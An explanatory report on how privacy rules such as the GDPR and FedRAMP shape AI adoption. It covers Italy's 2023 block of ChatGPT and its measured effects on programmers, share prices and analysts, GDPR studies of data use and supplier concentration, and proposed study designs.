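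A privacy assessment can cover the quality of an AI system's answers because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. If Copilot generates an answer for a lecturer that wrongly lists a student as having failed a course, it has created false personal data. SURF assessed Copilot as a general office assistant, so a university that wanted to use it to rank applicants would need to test it separately on real applications.

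### Security, accuracy and the number of suppliers

The checks in these cases examine quite different things.

| Check | Supplier's security | Use of personal data | Accuracy in the buyer's own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorisation | Yes | Partly | No |
| High-impact duties under M-25-21 | No | Yes | Yes, if the agency tests properly |
| The Supervisor's Microsoft 365 case | Partly | Yes | No |
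| SURF's Copilot assessment | Partly | Yes | Only in general use |

Security authorisation has some effect on decisions. An attacker who can alter a patient's record can change the treatment, and an approved tool gives staff less reason to use private accounts. FedRAMP also saves work because dozens of agencies can rely on one assessment instead of each sending the supplier its own questionnaire.

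Buyers risk treating authorisation as a general mark of quality. The VA's chat tools had permission to handle patient data before anyone had set up a system to track their mistakes. A model update can also change a service's accuracy without affecting its security.

The cost of FedRAMP authorisation may also keep small suppliers out. When Congress's auditors asked suppliers and agencies in 2024 what they had spent on it, the estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because few had kept proper accounts. If a supplier spends $1 million, that is half the revenue for a start-up expecting $2 million in federal sales, but 0.5 per cent for a company expecting $200 million. If the start-up decides not to apply, the agency cannot consider its tool for disability claims, even if that tool is the more accurate one.

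FedRAMP 20x should reduce this disadvantage, since a small company no longer needs a sponsor. But the priority route for AI partly restores it, because a company has to show that agencies already want its service. That is much easier for OpenAI than for a firm that built a good model for one kind of benefit claim. The smaller firm then has to compete with products that cost an agency a dollar a year.

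A small company can get around this by building its product on a large provider's authorised cloud and inheriting many of its security controls. Agencies can also run open-weight models there, so they have more choice of model than of cloud company. The purchasing rules alone don't explain why a few developers dominate, because the same companies also lead among private customers, who don't require FedRAMP authorisation.

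Agencies could share evidence about accuracy as they now share evidence about security. M-25-22 required GSA to set up an online repository of tools and resources for buying AI, and agencies could use it to publish the error rates they find. A result from the VA's patients wouldn't establish how the same model would perform on disability claims, but the next agency could compare it with its own test results. A small supplier with a better score could also use the published results to prove it.

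## Italy's block of ChatGPT and the measured effects of the GDPR

President Trump's ban on Claude applied only to American federal agencies. Three years earlier, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had used the GDPR to make ChatGPT unavailable throughout Italy for four weeks. The block came without warning and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italians who lost access to ChatGPT with similar people in nearby countries who kept it. Such comparisons are rare in research on privacy law because the GDPR took effect across the EU on a single day.

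### Why Italy blocked ChatGPT and what OpenAI changed

The Garante acted on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach had exposed some users' personal data and questions. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list its four grounds:

- OpenAI did not inform users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
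- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes false, which breached the GDPR's accuracy principle.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13.

OpenAI responded by cutting off users in Italy. On 11 April the Garante set out nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete before the block would end (Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023)). OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models, let people object to the use of their data, and ask users in Italy for their age. It also had to justify training on users' chats by consent or legitimate interests rather than by its contract with them.

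ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about a month after the order. The order covered only people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI responded by giving all European users a form to keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

None of the nine measures required OpenAI to test how well ChatGPT judged people. To address accuracy, the company had to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. This helps someone who discovers that ChatGPT has invented a criminal record for them, but it does little for a job applicant whose CV a recruiter pastes into the chatbot, because the applicant never sees the answer. Recruiters who returned to ChatGPT in May 2023 had better information about privacy but no new evidence of how well it ranked applicants.

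### A fine that a court annulled

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis (ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). It also accused the company of failing to report the breach and failing to run an information campaign the regulator had ordered in April 2023. OpenAI replied that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, ThePrint reports, which implies revenue of a little over €750,000.

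A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, without examining any of the alleged violations (Tribunale di Roma (2026)). The deciding issue was which country's regulator could act. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European office in one member state normally answers to that state's regulator for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and 20 days later the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

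The Garante had sent Ireland the evidence on ongoing violations and kept handling those it considered finished. The court rejected this division and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet made its final decision when the Irish office gained recognition. The judge argued that a regulator's powers should not depend on whether a violation is finished, since that is often unclear and belongs to the merits of the case.

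That rule is simpler, but it may leave no regulator able to act. The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape* doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish office. If it can't, a developer could launch a product from outside the EU, wait for regulators to investigate, and then end their cases by opening an office in an EU country. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled decision was the only final one in Europe on ChatGPT's launch. The Garante could appeal, but no appeal appears to have become public by early December 2026.

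The Garante has kept acting against chatbots. It restricted DeepSeek's service in January 2025, according to its annual report (Garante Privacy, 2026). In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI €158,000, according to the news agency Radiocor (2026). The power to suspend a service within days gives a regulator more influence over a developer than a fine issued 20 months later and overturned in court.

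### What happened to programmers

Programmers were among ChatGPT's keenest early users, and many publish their work on GitHub, a website that records the time and author of every change to a project. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used these records to estimate the effect of the block with a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how Italian users' activity changed after the block and subtracted the change among users in other countries. For example, if the share of active users fell from 24 to 22 per cent in Italy and from 24 to 23 per cent elsewhere, they would attribute a fall of one percentage point to the block.

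Kreitmeir and Raschky's widely circulated first result came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program fell by about half for two business days, then recovered. Other measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did the output of users without an organisation.

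The same economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which adds Spain, expands the sample to more than 36,000 users, and compares four working days before the block with four after it. They now find no significant effect on overall output. The table shows the change they attribute to the block, in percentage points, with the average share of users in brackets. An "issue" is a fault or request that someone has reported.

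| GitHub users | Produced any code that day | Closed an issue that day |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.6 (23.1%), not significant | −0.45 (1.4%) |
| Accounts from 2017 or later | +1.9 (23.4%), borderline | −0.2 (0.9%), not significant |
| Older accounts | −0.8 (22.9%), not significant | −0.8 (2.0%), borderline |

The first row shows no clear change in code output. Its margin of error runs from about −0.9 to +2.1 points, so the block is unlikely to have reduced the share of active programmers by more than about 4 per cent. Issue closing, which is routine work, fell by roughly a third.

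The gain among newer accounts is more surprising. These users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce output in the first two business days of the block, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in early 2023 gave wrong answers that beginners struggled to detect, though they concede that it may simply have been a distraction. They measure experience by the age of the account, so an experienced programmer who joined GitHub in 2018 counts as a beginner.

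*Beyond Code* (2025) reports the opposite effect for the same block, an immediate 8.7 per cent fall in Italian users' productivity. The results may differ partly because of different samples and measures of output. Because the block was so short, small choices about which days and users to include can change the results substantially.

Some people got around the block, which makes all these estimates less accurate as measures of the effect of losing ChatGPT. Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, jumped within days, as did use of Tor, which does the same. If 30 per cent of the programmers who relied on ChatGPT used such tools and lost nothing, an average fall of 8.7 per cent would mean a fall of 12.4 per cent for the rest. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, so staff may have turned to private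 devices.

Throughout Italy's block of ChatGPT, programmers there could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's models.

### What happened to share prices and forecasts

Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, sorted listed Italian companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or improve. The researchers matched these companies with others elsewhere in Europe in the same industry and of similar size and profitability. During the block, the more exposed Italian companies lost around 9 per cent of their value relative to the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies had the largest losses. The gap did not noticeably close in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

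Lost work can't explain a 9 per cent fall. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks would cost it about 0.5 per cent of its value, and no company lost anywhere near all its profit because ChatGPT was blocked. Investors may have concluded that Italy would keep restricting AI, which is how Bertomeu and colleagues interpret the lack of recovery. Other bad news may also have hit these companies in April 2023. The researchers ruled out a general European slump in AI-related industries, but matching can't control for every event in Italy that month.

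The value of the whole Italian stock market did not change significantly, so the figure doesn't show that the block made Italian business as a whole 9 per cent poorer. The less exposed companies may have gained some of what the others lost.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article by the same researchers, studies financial analysts, who predict companies' profits. It compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same company and still had ChatGPT. During the block, the analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts, and their forecasts became less accurate. The effect was larger for those whose earlier reports looked as if AI had helped to write them.

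The analysts' forecasts are the closest any of these studies comes to a consequential decision, because an analyst, like a loan officer, reads documents and predicts financial outcomes, but the forecasts concerned companies rather than individuals. None of the studies measured a hiring, credit or medical decision, and all of them concern a model from early 2023 that is far less capable than today's. A similar block now would probably disrupt much more work, because organisations have built AI models into their own software.

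### How the GDPR changed data, products and suppliers

Studies of the GDPR itself cover longer periods but need a comparison group outside the EU. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. Relative to comparable American firms, European firms reduced their data storage by 26 per cent and their computing by 15 per cent, so storage per unit of computing fell by about 13 per cent. They estimate that the GDPR affected firms as much as a 20 per cent increase in the cost of data would have.

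A lender that stored less data may have deleted old bank statements that predicted nothing, as data minimisation requires, or it may have lost records it needed to train an accurate model. The cloud company's figures don't distinguish between these cases because they measure how much data a firm kept, not what the firm decided with it.

Less data does not always mean worse predictions. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied a company that tracked customers on travel websites. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5 per cent fewer customers, but it could track the remaining ones for longer, and its predictions did not become significantly worse. Lenders can't assume the same result, because people who object to the use of their data may differ from other borrowers in ways that affect credit risk.

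The GDPR also affected which products existed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It estimates that the law made about a third of the available apps disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps surely had few users. The fall in new apps is more relevant to AI, because an employer can't choose a specialised screening tool that nobody has launched.

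Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent.

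Market concentration can rise even when no supplier gains a customer. Suppose three suppliers have 50, 30 and 20 customers. A standard index of concentration adds the squares of their market shares, giving 0.38. If the smallest supplier loses half its customers and they don't switch to another supplier, the index rises 14 per cent, to 0.43.

By the end of 2018 both changes had mostly faded, except in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention. The lasting effect is therefore smaller than the one first measured. The early figures also concern websites, which can drop a supplier by deleting a few lines of code. A hospital that has connected a model to its patient records can't switch nearly as easily, so a choice it makes under legal pressure may last longer.

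### What firms give as their reasons

According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. The GDPR hardly changed between those years, so it can't have caused the increase, and it didn't prevent it. The share ranged from 42 per cent in Denmark to about 5 per cent in Romania, though the GDPR applies in both. National regulators enforce it differently, but skills, wealth and firm size are likelier explanations for a gap that large.

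Eurostat's survey asks firms that considered AI but don't use it whether their reasons include cost, lack of expertise, unclear legal consequences or concerns about data protection. In Germany's 2024 version, for example, the most common reason was a lack of knowledge (71 per cent), followed by unclear legal consequences (58 per cent) and data protection (53 per cent).

These percentages leave out firms that never considered AI. If a fifth of firms without AI had considered it, the 53 per cent would amount to about 11 per cent of all firms without AI. Firms can also give several reasons, so one that would have rejected AI on cost alone may still cite data protection.

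Even an honest manager can't observe what the firm would have done without the law. Managers may also cite privacy because it is a more respectable reason than not understanding the technology. The survey also misses firms that adopted a different kind of AI because of the law. A bank that wanted a frontier model but bought a scorecard-like machine-learning model for legal reasons counts as an AI user, and only non-users are asked why they avoided AI.

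Comparing similar firms with and without a rule avoids these problems because it relies on what firms did, not on what their managers believe. If the firms are similar and would have changed in similar ways without the rule, the difference between them is the rule's effect. The studies of Italy made this kind of comparison but did not measure the right outcomes.

### Delay or a different choice

Technology companies often complain that privacy law delays products that Europeans eventually get. The Italian block was one such delay, since ChatGPT returned after 28 days with the same models. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, months after its first release elsewhere. Dutch universities that followed their IT cooperative's advice waited about nine months for Microsoft's Copilot.

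If delay were the only effect, organisations would miss the chance to make better decisions in the meantime, but they would also avoid the mistakes that come from using an immature product. Newer GitHub users in April 2023 may even have been better off waiting.

But a short delay caused by privacy law can change which model an organization uses for years. Suppose a hospital can't use its preferred model for nine months, and in the second month it signs a three-year contract for another. When the preferred model becomes available, the hospital still has more than two years left on the contract.

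The research on websites and apps supports this second view, at least for suppliers. Large developers can pay lawyers, negotiate with regulators and return to the market, as OpenAI did, while a small company may leave or never enter. Germany's main credit bureau also changed the kind of score it sells, though the law was probably only one of its reasons. Privacy law seems more likely to influence which supplier an organisation chooses than whether it eventually uses AI. This conclusion deserves moderate confidence because, although the dates of delays are easy to check, there is no record of which product a hospital would have bought under a different law.

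### A study that could measure the effect on decisions

Britain has created a good opportunity for such a study. Since February 2026, British employers have had more freedom to let software reject applicants, while employers in Ireland remain under the original Article 22. Many companies recruit in both countries, so researchers could compare how hiring changed in their British and Irish branches, using data that starts well before February 2026 to check that the branches had been following similar trends.

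They would need to record which system each branch used, since the same rule could lead one to a scorecard and another to a language model. They would also need applicants' sex, age and ethnicity, the results of appeals, and some measure of whether the people hired did well. The last is the hardest to get, because a company learns how its new employees perform but not how rejected applicants would have performed, just as a lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

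Lenders could solve this by approving a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off. If many of them repaid, the model would be refusing too many good borrowers. The lender would lose some money on those who did not repay, and it would have to make sure that nobody received a loan they could not afford.

Hospitals are easier to study because a patient's illness usually becomes clear whatever the model recommended. A health ministry could randomly choose half of a group of hospitals and give them a ready-made contract, a draft impact assessment and legal advice for using a frontier model. The same privacy law would apply to all the hospitals, but compliance would be cheaper for the half that received this help. Specialists who didn't know which group a case came from would then check a sample of triage decisions.

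By a common rule of thumb, the study would need about 13,800 independent cases in each group to detect a fall in the error rate from 10 to 9 per cent. Cases from the same hospital resemble one another, so each adds less information. With 500 cases per hospital and a modest correlation of 0.01 between them, researchers would need six times as many cases, or about 165 hospitals in each group. With only ten hospitals in each group, they could reliably detect only changes of about four percentage points or more.

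Legal help would also change only some hospitals' choices. If 60 per cent of hospitals with help and 20 per cent of those without it adopted a frontier model, the help would have raised adoption by 40 percentage points. To lower the error rate of the whole group with help by one point, the model would have to lower it by 2.5 points in the hospitals that adopted it because of the help.
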